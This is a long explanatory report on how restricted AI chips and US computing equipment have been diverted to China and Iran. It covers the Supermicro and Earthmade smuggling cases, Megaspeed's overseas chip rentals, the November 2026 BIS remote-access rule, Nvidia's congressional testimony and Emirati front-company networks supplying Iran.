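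A sale that needs no licence does not go through the earlier check. If Company-1 was Thai, officials examined its business only after the servers had left Supermicro, and by December 2025 seven months had passed since the largest known diversion.

Counting boxes failed because the serial numbers were on stickers, which the people who controlled the warehouse could move to other machines. Opening a box would not necessarily have helped, because the replicas were built to look like servers. But a working GPU reports its own serial number to the software that runs it, so an inspector could have exposed a warehouse full of replicas by picking twenty machines at random and having them switched on.

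It should have been suspicious that the servers were still in boxes, because AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and a company that had really spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them would want them running within weeks. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 2,107 of them would need about 21 megawatts, plus cooling. A site that size has a grid connection, electricity bills and a lot of waste heat, all much harder to fake than a stack of boxes. BIS had issued guidance on signs of diversion in May 2025, and some of those signs concern data centres specifically, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Supporters of location verification hope to get some of this evidence from the chips themselves.

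### The same detour without insiders

Lui allegedly used a similar route on a smaller scale. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026 for smuggling, conspiring to violate export controls and conspiring to launder money, and agents arrested him two days later. His company, Earthmade, bought servers from American manufacturers in 2023 and 2024, allegedly using false documents that named permitted users outside China. Freight companies took the servers to Malaysia and Singapore, where they could be sent without a licence, and from there the servers went on to China.

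In January 2024 Lui emailed an alleged co-conspirator that a Malaysian company wanted 70 servers, according to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026). The email included a compliance form in which the company acknowledged that it could not pass the servers on to restricted destinations. Lui then ordered 27 of them. RedState's *America Builds It, China Gets It* (2026) reports that the packing list for the shipment to Kuala Lumpur also forbade sending the GPUs to China without a licence. Nobody appears to have checked whether the company kept the promise on the form, and two months later, according to prosecutors, all 27 servers had gone to a Chinese buyer.

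Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge for moving servers, so payments of that size to a server seller suggest the companies were passing on a customer's money. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official said Lui had sold the servers to the Chinese government, though the accounts of the 27-server deal mention only a Chinese buyer.

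STL.News probably confuses Lui's case with the Supermicro case when it says that Lui's indictment describes dummy servers. Its wording closely follows a Justice Department official's March statement about the Supermicro case, and the other reports on Lui don't mention dummy servers.

| | Supermicro case | Earthmade case |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged organisers | A co-founder and a manager of the manufacturer, with an outside broker | The owner of a small California reseller |
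| Period of the sales | 2024–2025 | 2023–2024 |
| Alleged route | United States, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | United States, Malaysia or Singapore, China |
| Value | $2.5 billion bought, of which at least $510 million diverted in a few weeks | More than $300 million smuggled |
| Position in December 2026 | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive | Indicted, no verdict |

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The requirement covers the main transit countries in both cases. An applicant can still lie about the end user, but BIS can look into the buyer before the servers leave.

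### What insiders add

If Lui's price is a fair guide, $510 million buys about 1,800 servers, or 14,500 GPUs. That is more than six times what Hsu is thought to have got to China, and the servers allegedly moved in about three weeks. A single buyer who properly linked all those GPUs could train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in about two and a half months. The full $2.5 billion would buy some 71,000 GPUs at the same price. The true GPU counts are probably lower because B200 servers cost more, but each B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H100. Nobody has shown that all of these servers went to China or to a single customer. Still, 71,000 is not far from the 100,000 or more that Heim thought a frontier model needs.

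Lui's case shows that an outsider can also move a lot of hardware, given two years and customers with money, but he could not decide who got the newest chips. Demand for B200s exceeded supply in early 2025, yet Liaw was able to promise an entire batch to a buyer of his choosing. Buying complete servers from the maker also spared the Chinese customers the trouble Hsu's customers had with loose baseboards.

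### Denials, pleas and open investigations

Supermicro is not a defendant. In March it put Liaw and Chang on leave, cut ties with Sun and said that their alleged conduct broke company policy. Liaw resigned from the board the next day. In a letter to stakeholders (Supermicro, 2026), chief executive Charles Liang called the company "a victim of the elaborate schemes orchestrated by these individuals". Supermicro had pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally sending computer equipment to Iran.

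On 20 August the company announced that an investigation led by independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged smuggling or that Supermicro had sold restricted products to banned customers. Gerut notes that the company gave few details. The finding about sales is compatible with the indictment, because on paper Supermicro sold to Company-1, which was allowed to buy. The investigation led the company to dismiss some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its rules.

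Nvidia said in March that diversion was "a losing proposition across the board" and that enforcement was "rigorous and effective". After Lui's arrest it repeated that smuggling does not pay, according to Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*. The arrests lend some support to these claims. But prosecutors say Company-1 kept buying for most of two years, despite holds, audits and news of other people's arrests, and that its customers kept paying.

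Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported, and is free on a $5 million bond. He faces up to 20 years in prison on the main charge. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro, because the subpoena might produce documents useful to the defence. EconoTimes now gives 3 May 2027 as his court date, so the trial may have been delayed again.

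Sun pleaded guilty in October or November 2026, depending on the report. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including a conspiracy to obstruct justice that was not among the original charges. Under the plea agreement, he must give information and testify if prosecutors ask him to. He is in home detention in New York, and the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027, which leaves time for him to appear at Liaw's trial first. A jury would still have to decide what Liaw knew, because Sun's plea establishes only his own guilt.

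Other governments have opened their own cases. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that it was investigating Supermicro and had received only limited cooperation, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. In Taiwan, investigators detained four Supermicro employees for questioning in July, and prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August. The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with B300s, a newer chip than any named in the New York indictment, reached China.

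## Chips rented abroad: Megaspeed and the rule on remote access

Hsu and Lui's customers wanted servers inside China, but a Chinese company that needs only computing power can use servers in Malaysia over the internet. Until November 2026, many companies believed this was legal. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of sending restricted Nvidia chips on to China and of renting out others to Chinese firms. It denies wrongdoing, and no court has found that it broke the law.

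### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. In 2024 Megaspeed committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia GPUs within a year. Bloomberg later counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware imported between 2023 and November 2025. That made Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. At the price in the Lui case, $4.6 billion would buy about 130,000 H100s in servers. The real number is probably lower, because Megaspeed reportedly also received newer, more expensive models.

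The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times investigation from October 2025.

Megaspeed says its headquarters are in Singapore. If it is actually a Chinese company, the 2023 rule made its purchases unlawful without a licence, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

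### The suspicion of diversion

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia, according to the same Arabic summary. People familiar with the inspection said that Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, and US officials worried that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the inspector left. They also suspected, without conclusive evidence, that some chips had already reached China. The unopened boxes were a warning sign, as they were at Company-1's warehouses a year later, although such boxes may only mean that a building is still waiting for power or cooling.

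The Commerce and Justice Departments gave their own account in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. MeriTalk summarises the sequence:

- In 2024 Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company.
- In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean authorities inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, who ran it. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list the same month.
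- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* quotes the departments as promising to pursue Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". That is not an accusation, and there appears to be no public report of charges against the company. Singapore's police are also investigating whether it broke local law.

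The no-sell list may not have stopped the supply. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, either from Nvidia or through third parties. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If so, the department was allowing deliveries to a company it was investigating for diversion. The same article says Megaspeed allegedly helped move about $2 billion worth of chips into China, but Shilov says $2 billion is the value of the chips Megaspeed bought. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of those chips, if any, entered China.

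In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 October 2025, Senator Cotton's office (2025) called Megaspeed "yet another case of diversion", as though investigators had already proved it.

On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, so it will normally refuse licences to supply them. The department cited a significant risk of diversion, which is enough for a listing but much less than a prosecutor would have to prove. Megaspeed calls itself a "legitimate and lawful business" and says that press reports about it lack verifiable evidence, according to Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*.

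### How renting works

A customer who rents AI chips opens an account with the data centre's operator, uploads data and a program, and controls the work from anywhere with an internet connection. When training is finished, the customer downloads the weights. At one gigabit per second, a model with 70 billion weights takes about 19 minutes to download. Only the server went through customs, months earlier, when it was shipped to a buyer in Malaysia who was allowed to have it.

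Renting chips abroad has clear advantages for the customer over smuggling them. The operator owns the hardware openly, so it can get repairs and support from the maker, and nobody has to relabel anything. Nvidia's argument that smuggled chips are a poor investment does not apply.

US export controls mainly restricted where chips were sent. The October 2023 rule also required a licence for chips sent to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly address whether a chip is "for" a Chinese company that only rents it. In 2025 BIS also said that it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited such rentals. In mid-2026 it confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed a licence to obtain the chips themselves, according to CM Trade Law's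 *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). So Chinese companies could not buy the best chips abroad but could apparently rent them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers.

The National Law Review asks why anyone would smuggle chips into China when renting them out to Chinese customers seemed to be legal. This somewhat weakens the suspicion that Megaspeed diverted its hardware, but does not rule it out. Some users, especially military ones, would not want to run their work on a foreign company's machines, and the prices in the smuggling cases show that buyers would pay well to have chips in China.

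### Alibaba and ByteDance

Most of the public evidence about the Chinese renters comes from the press. In a letter to Lutnick on 15 November 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Neither company has been charged over this, and it may have been legal under the usual reading of the rules at the time.

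Alibaba also has a financial link to Megaspeed through its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, which is one of the seven listed companies. The Financial Times found that Apex had provided financing through Speedmatrix, which pledged its business as collateral, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba says that it will contest the Entity List designation and that Apex has never diverted restricted chips. That denial would still be true if Alibaba had financed Megaspeed to use Megaspeed's servers remotely, without moving the chips.

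### The November 2026 rule

BIS released an interim rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. This was unusual because BIS normally writes its own rules.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) lists Iran among the 22 embargoed countries, along with China, Russia, North Korea and Cuba.

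TPP measures a single chip, so the rule adds up the TPP of all the chips these customers can use. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758 H100s. The National Law Review calculated the figures below for the newer chips, and the A100 figure comes from the same division.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
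| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 (95 servers of eight) |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

At Lui's price, 95 H100 servers would cost about $27 million. Megaspeed's reported purchases total about 170 times that. A customer with 758 H100s would need roughly four years to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, or five months to train a model that takes a tenth of the computing. The threshold is therefore high enough for universities and smaller companies, but too low for a developer to train a large model in a reasonable time.

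The rule counts data centres together if they share workloads, even when only the internet connects them, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one customer's work among several buildings. Using another company as an intermediary doesn't help either, because the rule covers a firm outside China that trains or supplies models for a Chinese user, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

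In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. The new rule expects a chip supplier to obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses, BIS will presume that the supplier knows about the forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. In the Supermicro and Lui cases, the sellers had the buyer's word that it was the real user, but under the new rule the supplier must also find out about the buyer's customers.

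The requirement also applies after delivery. A data centre that later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies needs authorisation for chips it already has, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, if the supplier reports it to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify.

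The embargo already keeps American companies and their foreign subsidiaries from selling computing to Iran at any scale. The new rule restricts the supply of chips to a data centre with no American owner only if the data centre rents more than 12 million TPP to companies from Iran and the other listed places.

The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil is a separate part of the same rule and applies regardless of who rents the chips. It exempts buyers with an American headquarters or parent, so Microsoft can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a local competitor cannot. As a condition of the exemption, the exporter must report each month what it shipped, how much and to whom. The exemption does not cover the remote-access control, so Microsoft's supplier would still need a licence if that data centre were going to rent more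 than the threshold to Chinese companies.

BIS can add more countries and has threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister had said a few days earlier that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. For the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, BIS loosened its controls, announcing in July 2026 that the Emirati government and certain companies could receive advanced chips there without a licence.

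### Objections and replies

Lawyers have objected most sharply to BIS's new reading of an older rule. Alongside the new threshold, BIS now interprets a 2023 control as covering data centres whose main user is a Chinese company, and it maintains that the control always meant this. Companies that rented out chips in good faith may therefore have been breaking the law for three years. The National Law Review mocks the agency for announcing a prohibition that nobody had been able to see.

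BIS has a textual argument, because "for an entity" can naturally include a data centre built to serve one Chinese customer. But a company could reasonably have relied on the agency's 2025 statements. That would make a wilful violation hard to prove, though BIS could still impose a civil fine. The reinterpretation could matter for Megaspeed because renting chips to Chinese firms, the lesser suspicion against it, might then be a violation even if investigators never trace a chip to China.

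The rule also has gaps. It does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent computing in Texas that a supplier would need a licence to support in Malaysia, although American investigators can subpoena the Texas data centre's records. A&O Shearman notes that the duty on existing data centres applies to those providing a "significant volume" of computing, which the rule does not define. The firm thinks the term probably means more than 12 million TPP.

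Critics also ask why the rule took so long. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Framework in May 2025 and did not replace it for eighteen months. In January 2026 the House of Representatives overwhelmingly passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export controls (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The rule came ten months later, four days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over reports that included his relationship with Alice Huang, who is not a family member. Cantwell accused Commerce of leaving the rental route open and delaying action against Megaspeed despite repeated national security warnings.

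The New York Times reported that Lutnick had tried to weaken the restrictions. It described a data centre in Malaysia, due to open in 2027, that would supply a Chinese technology giant with computing from hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers. The data centre's operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. The joint statement, issued the day after the rule, credited Lutnick's department with "excellent work" on Megaspeed and noted that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. BIS presents the rule as a response to rapid advances in cloud computing. This explains the need for a rule better than its timing, because companies were already renting chips to Chinese customers on a large scale when BIS dropped the earlier framework.

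Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, criticized the Entity List decision because Commerce had not given Megaspeed a "Footnote 4" designation, which extends a listing to more goods made abroad with American technology. He argued that the listing would therefore hardly affect Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia chips, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, however, BIS's foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already covers them. That seems the better reading, and it would mean the missing designation matters only for weaker chips.

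### What Nvidia has said about smuggling

In 2023 Jensen Huang told Bloomberg, "I counted every one of those chips and I know where they went," according to a report that Senator Elizabeth Warren later read to him. For the next two years, Nvidia publicly maintained that smuggling was against its interests and that it had seen no proof of it. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* reports that when the Commerce Department asked the company in late 2024 how its chips were reaching China, a spokesperson answered that grey-market resales "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". In October 2025, four months after putting Megaspeed on the no-sell list, Nvidia said there was no evidence that its chips were being smuggled to China through Megaspeed.

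The Supermicro charges made Nvidia's general denial harder to maintain. Warren and Senator Jim Banks wrote to Lutnick in March 2026 that Huang's claims of no diversion "were contradicted by reporting available" at the time, according to 3DTested's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*. By then, Nvidia mainly argued that smuggling was unprofitable.

Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, and on 1 December he answered questions from House committee leaders behind closed doors for nearly twelve hours. There is no public transcript, so his answers are known only from lawmakers. They said that he claimed to have been unaware of concerns that Megaspeed might be evading export controls, and that he often could not recall things. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that lawmakers said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim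 Teter, contradicted him in testimony the next day. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Nvidia "probably had controls like a video game chip making company".

On 3 December Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He blamed a complicated supply chain and attributed the diversion to "our customers' customers' customer". In his written testimony he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it suspected of diverting them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*.

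Huang conceded less about Megaspeed, saying that Nvidia had found no proof that the company smuggled chips but was still investigating. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he also said Teter had put Megaspeed on the no-sell list after it blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. So by June 2025 Nvidia distrusted Megaspeed enough to stop selling to it, but left that out when it later said it had no evidence of smuggling.

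Huang told the senators he first suspected diversion "around 2025" and had learned of the Megaspeed investigation in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. If lawmakers described his closed testimony accurately, these statements are hard to reconcile with his being unaware of any concerns about the company.

The dates matter to Congress because Jensen Huang had a relationship with Alice Huang from late 2024 to early 2026, while Commerce was investigating her company, and did not disclose it to Nvidia's board or the government. Press reports say US intelligence officials concluded she had passed information to Chinese intelligence. CNN found that officials disagreed about the evidence that China had recruited her, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion. Beijing rejects the allegation, and prosecutors have brought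 no public charges against her. Jensen Huang told the committee that he did not believe she was a spy and that he had not given her confidential information.

Warren asked him whether his 2023 claim to have counted every chip had been true. He replied, "I made statements that were truthful," according to The New Republic's *Bombshell About Iran Using Nvidia Chips Drops at Worst Time for CEO*. But when senators pressed him about military uses of Nvidia's chips, including a report about a satellite that Iran had bought from China, he said of identifying end users, "We don't have a system that enables that to happen" (quoted in Stephen N R, 2026, *American chips, Iranian strikes*). That answer fits the court cases far better than his 2023 claim, since in most of them Nvidia's chips passed through at least two other companies before they disappeared.

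Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Huang also described Fleet Intelligence, a technology Nvidia has developed to help detect diverted chips.

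## Front companies in the Emirates: how US computing equipment reached Iran

The people accused of supplying Iran mostly bought equipment that any office, railway or data centre might use, such as network switches, small industrial computers and encryption devices, whereas the Chinese customers in the smuggling cases wanted a few models of scarce processor. Much of the equipment for Iran went first to the United Arab Emirates. Dubai is a short voyage from Bandar Abbas, Iran's main container port, and thousands of companies in the Emirates' free zones (trading areas with their own customs and company rules) import and resell goods for a living. For an American seller, shipping to one of these companies is an ordinary export to a friendly country, unless the seller knows where the goods are going next.

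### Jamshid Ghomi and 250 tonnes of networking equipment

Federal agents arrested Jamshid Ghomi in California on 3 June 2026, and prosecutors accused him of conspiring to break the US embargo on Iran. Ghomi, a 63-year-old dual US-Iranian citizen, founded and runs Faraz Pardaz Rayaneh (FPR), a computer networking company in Tehran. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Iran Tech Company Arrested on Federal Charge*, the main public account of the case, summarises a criminal complaint, and everything in the complaint is still an allegation.

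Ghomi allegedly did much of the buying himself. Between 2011 and 2023 he used his own eBay and PayPal accounts for hundreds of purchases and had the sellers ship to intermediaries in the Emirates. Most of these orders seem to date from the early years, since Iran Watch's *CEO of Iran Tech Company Arrested on Federal Charge* (2026) reports more than 400 between 2011 and 2015. In 2023 he negotiated directly with suppliers in Minnesota and Nebraska, and an Emirati front company passed the goods on to FPR.

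Prosecutors say that Dubai freight forwarders and other middlemen helped him smuggle more than 250 metric tons of networking equipment into Iran between 2014 and 2018 by concealing its destination. The eBay orders can hardly account for that much, because spread over 400 purchases it would come to more than 600 kilograms each, and an ordinary network switch weighs less than 20. If the figure is right, FPR must have had other large suppliers. The Justice Department's announcement does not specify how much of the equipment was American.

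Ghomi allegedly told his associates in the Emirates to keep his name off the shipping papers and to leave invoices out of shipments bound for Iran. At least twice, he allegedly told them to hide American computer equipment inside larger consignments. The group called Iran "Motherland" in their messages. Some of the invoices and software licences he received warned that export to Iran was illegal, which would help prosecutors prove that he broke the law wilfully.

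FPR sold more than $10 million worth of goods a year to hundreds of Iranian companies and government bodies. Prosecutors call the nuclear and military share of these sales small but significant. They say FPR supplied American networking equipment from 2017 to 2023 to the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, which runs the country's uranium enrichment, and registered with it as an approved vendor. FPR also allegedly sold to the defence ministry and its affiliates from 2014 to 2022. Inside Iran, the parties don't seem to have hidden the ministry's role, since a contract that Ghomi signed in 2017 named it as the buyer.

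The payments also took an indirect route. FPR put its revenue into an account at a sanctioned Iranian bank and moved money from there to Ghomi. Within days, trading companies and exchange houses in the British Virgin Islands, Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates wired matching sums to his American accounts, with descriptions such as "For Consulting Fees". This looks like a common arrangement in which an exchange house takes rials in Iran and pays out dollars it already holds abroad, so no Iranian bank has to send money abroad.

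Ghomi allegedly brought more than $15 million into the United States this way and told the tax authorities it was a foreign inheritance. He never reported an annual income above $20,684, and in seven years he claimed a tax credit meant for low earners. He also reported $1.7 million in mortgage interest and owned a house that prosecutors value at $35 million. IRS criminal investigators and BIS led the case together. The Justice Department has not explained what first drew their attention, but his tax returns would have stood out even if the shipping papers had been in order.

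He faces up to 20 years in prison. He did not enter a plea at his first court appearance, and the court set his arraignment for 13 July (Watts and Pereira, 2026, *California CEO accused of selling computer equipment to Iran*). There appears to be no public report of a plea, indictment or trial date since.

### Spare parts for the railways

Bahram Ostovari's case shows that exporting even low-powered computers to Iran can violate the embargo. Ostovari, a US permanent resident since 2020, runs a Tehran company that builds signalling and communications systems for Iranian railways and metros. Agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport on 10 July 2025.

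In *Iranian Engineering Company CEO Arrested for Allegedly Shipping Sophisticated Electronics*, Kim, Burkhard and Albright examine the indictment for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear proliferation. Ostovari allegedly bought goods through two Emirati companies he owned, MH-SYS in the Jebel Ali free zone and Match Systech in Dubai, and named them as the users when suppliers asked. In March 2024, for instance, Match Systech ordered 75 power supply modules from a Massachusetts manufacturer, whose invoice allowed export only to the declared country and user. That November the modules went by sea from Jebel Ali to Bandar Abbas, Iran, described as "electrical spare parts".

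Four years earlier, in May 2020, a BIS officer had asked an MH-SYS employee who was using some microcontroller kits and radio amplifiers. Ostovari told the employee to describe them as "samples for evaluation" that MH-SYS had not sold and, if BIS wanted to see them, to say that the company kept samples for only six months. The goods had already gone to Iran in January 2019, according to the indictment. Kim and colleagues describe an exchange of emails but no visit, and the alleged shipments continued for years.

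The U.S. Department of Justice said the company in Tehran received "sophisticated computer processors". The processors that needed a BIS licence for Iran were 82 Intel Atoms, cheap, low-power chips that a Taiwanese manufacturer had built into computers for trains. One of the two models, the E3845, dates from 2013 and is far less powerful than any AI accelerator, but its clock speed of 1.91 gigahertz is 76 times the 25-megahertz limit on the American control list for Iran.

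Ostovari pleaded not guilty to four counts and was free on a $1.3 million bond. The court first set his trial for September 2025, but it is not clear from public reports whether the trial took place or how it ended. Kim and colleagues argue that Iranian military bodies could have used the same route for drone parts. That is plausible, though the customers in the indictment are railways.

### Orders in the name of American firms

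Ghomi and Ostovari allegedly bought through real companies in the Emirates. A third network, made up of Ali Majd Sepehr, his Iranian company Sorena and their associates, pretended to be American. OFAC sanctioned them on 29 May 2026, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Network Defrauding U.S. Firms to Supply Tehran’s Military*.

Sepehr created internet domains that imitated those of small American businesses, and an Iranian living in Italy paid for the registrations from an American account. Posing as these businesses, Sepehr ordered network security equipment, encryption hardware and software from other small American companies. An intermediary, Mohammadali Mansour Darehshiri, paid freight forwarders in the United States to store the goods and ship them to the Emirates. Two Dubai companies, Green Light Computer and Al Kawther Neon, received the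 goods, and Darehshiri arranged their shipment to Iran.

This looked like a domestic sale to the seller. Hsu lied to Lenovo in a similar way about who would use his first order, but he had a real Texas company, while Sepehr used other people's companies.

The network is accused of fraud as well as smuggling. Iran Watch's *Sanctioning Iranian-Affiliated Fraud Network Targeting American Companies* (2026) includes the State Department's statement that dozens of American technology companies lost millions of dollars. A few million dollars divided among several dozen victims is perhaps $100,000 each, less than half the price of one H100 server. Small suppliers may ship equipment worth that much to a customer whose name they recognise, but they would be less likely to ship a truckload of AI servers that way.

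Sepehr also tried to buy spectrum analysers, which display radio signals by frequency, and detectors for hidden electronics such as listening devices. The Treasury says these were for a company that Iran's defence ministry controls. OFAC does not have to prove its case in court before it lists someone, so most of the evidence behind these statements is not public.

### A satellite antenna at Jebel Ali

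The Emirates also served as a stopover for Chinese goods. In May 2026 the Financial Times, citing leaked contracts and shipping records, reported that the IRGC's aerospace force had bought military-grade satellite communications equipment from China through Telesun, a company in the emirate of Ras al Khaimah. The shipment weighed about 1.8 tonnes and filled six large cases, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. It included a motorised antenna 4.5 metres across. This purchase is separate from the satellite that Iran reportedly bought from China.

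LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, reports that the papers described the cargo as "antennas and accessories" and named an Iranian telecommunications company, Ertebatat Faragostar Kish, as the recipient. That company was not under Western sanctions, but its contract was for Saman Industrial Group, which the United States had sanctioned in December 2023 as a cover for the IRGC's missile and drone research.

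Rambler's *Иранские военные могли получить спутниковую технику из Китая*, a Russian summary, reports that a Chinese container ship brought the goods to Jebel Ali on 28 August 2025 and that the Iranian ship Rama III collected them on 23 November. The UN resolutions that forbid supplies to Iran's missile programme came back into force on 27 September, so Emirati officials had a possible legal ground to stop the container during its last eight weeks in port. But they would have had to know about Saman, and the shipping papers named somebody else.

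On the way to Iran, the Rama III broadcast false coordinates. Merchant ships transmit their identity and position by radio to avoid collisions, and anyone with a receiver can track them. The Rama III's signals placed it near Oman, but satellite images showed it elsewhere and later showed a matching ship in the port of Bandar Abbas.

NDTV adds that the IRGC later used "similar" communications equipment in attacks on American bases, but this does not show that the IRGC used this antenna, or even that the antenna was working by then.

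| Route | Main goods | How the buyers concealed Iran | Basis and position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghomi and FPR | Networking, security and encryption equipment | Emirati intermediaries, missing invoices, goods inside larger shipments | Criminal complaint, no reported plea |
| Ostovari | Industrial computers, microcontrollers, power supplies | His own Emirati companies as declared users, "spare parts" label | Indictment, plea of not guilty, outcome unclear |
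| Sepehr and Sorena | Network security and encryption products | False American customers, then two Dubai companies | Treasury sanctions |
| Telesun | Chinese satellite antenna equipment | Civilian recipient on paper, false ship positions | Press report based on leaked documents |

### The defence ministry's own buyers

FPR was a private company, and the military was one of its hundreds of customers. On 29 October 2026, Reuters described a much larger system in an investigation with the risk consultancy 240 Analytics, which The Jerusalem Post reprinted in *Iran's hidden web of military agencies*. The investigation found more than 5,000 agencies that are named "MOD", for Ministry of Defence, plus a number, and that all share the ministry's address in Tehran. On paper they date from the day of the Iranian revolution in 1979, but most were created in 2013, when Iran was under heavy sanctions.

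Noam Binstok, an economist at 240 Analytics, noticed the pattern in June 2025 while working through leaked documents from Bank Sepah, which pays the IRGC's salaries. NDTV's *Inside Iran's Secret $2 Billion Military Supply Web Operating Under US' Nose* reports that 36 of the agencies held $1.2 billion in foreign currency at the end of 2024. Each agency has an 11-digit identification number that appears across invoices, bank accounts and shipping papers, so the researchers could trace purchases even when they went through a front company. They had about 19,000 import records and checked some of them against satellite images and other sources.

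Intermediaries whom the Iranians call trustees sell oil abroad, keep the proceeds there and spend them on the goods. Records for 97 percent of the shipments that Reuters reviewed describe payment "without currency transfer". As in Ghomi's alleged payments, no money crosses the border.

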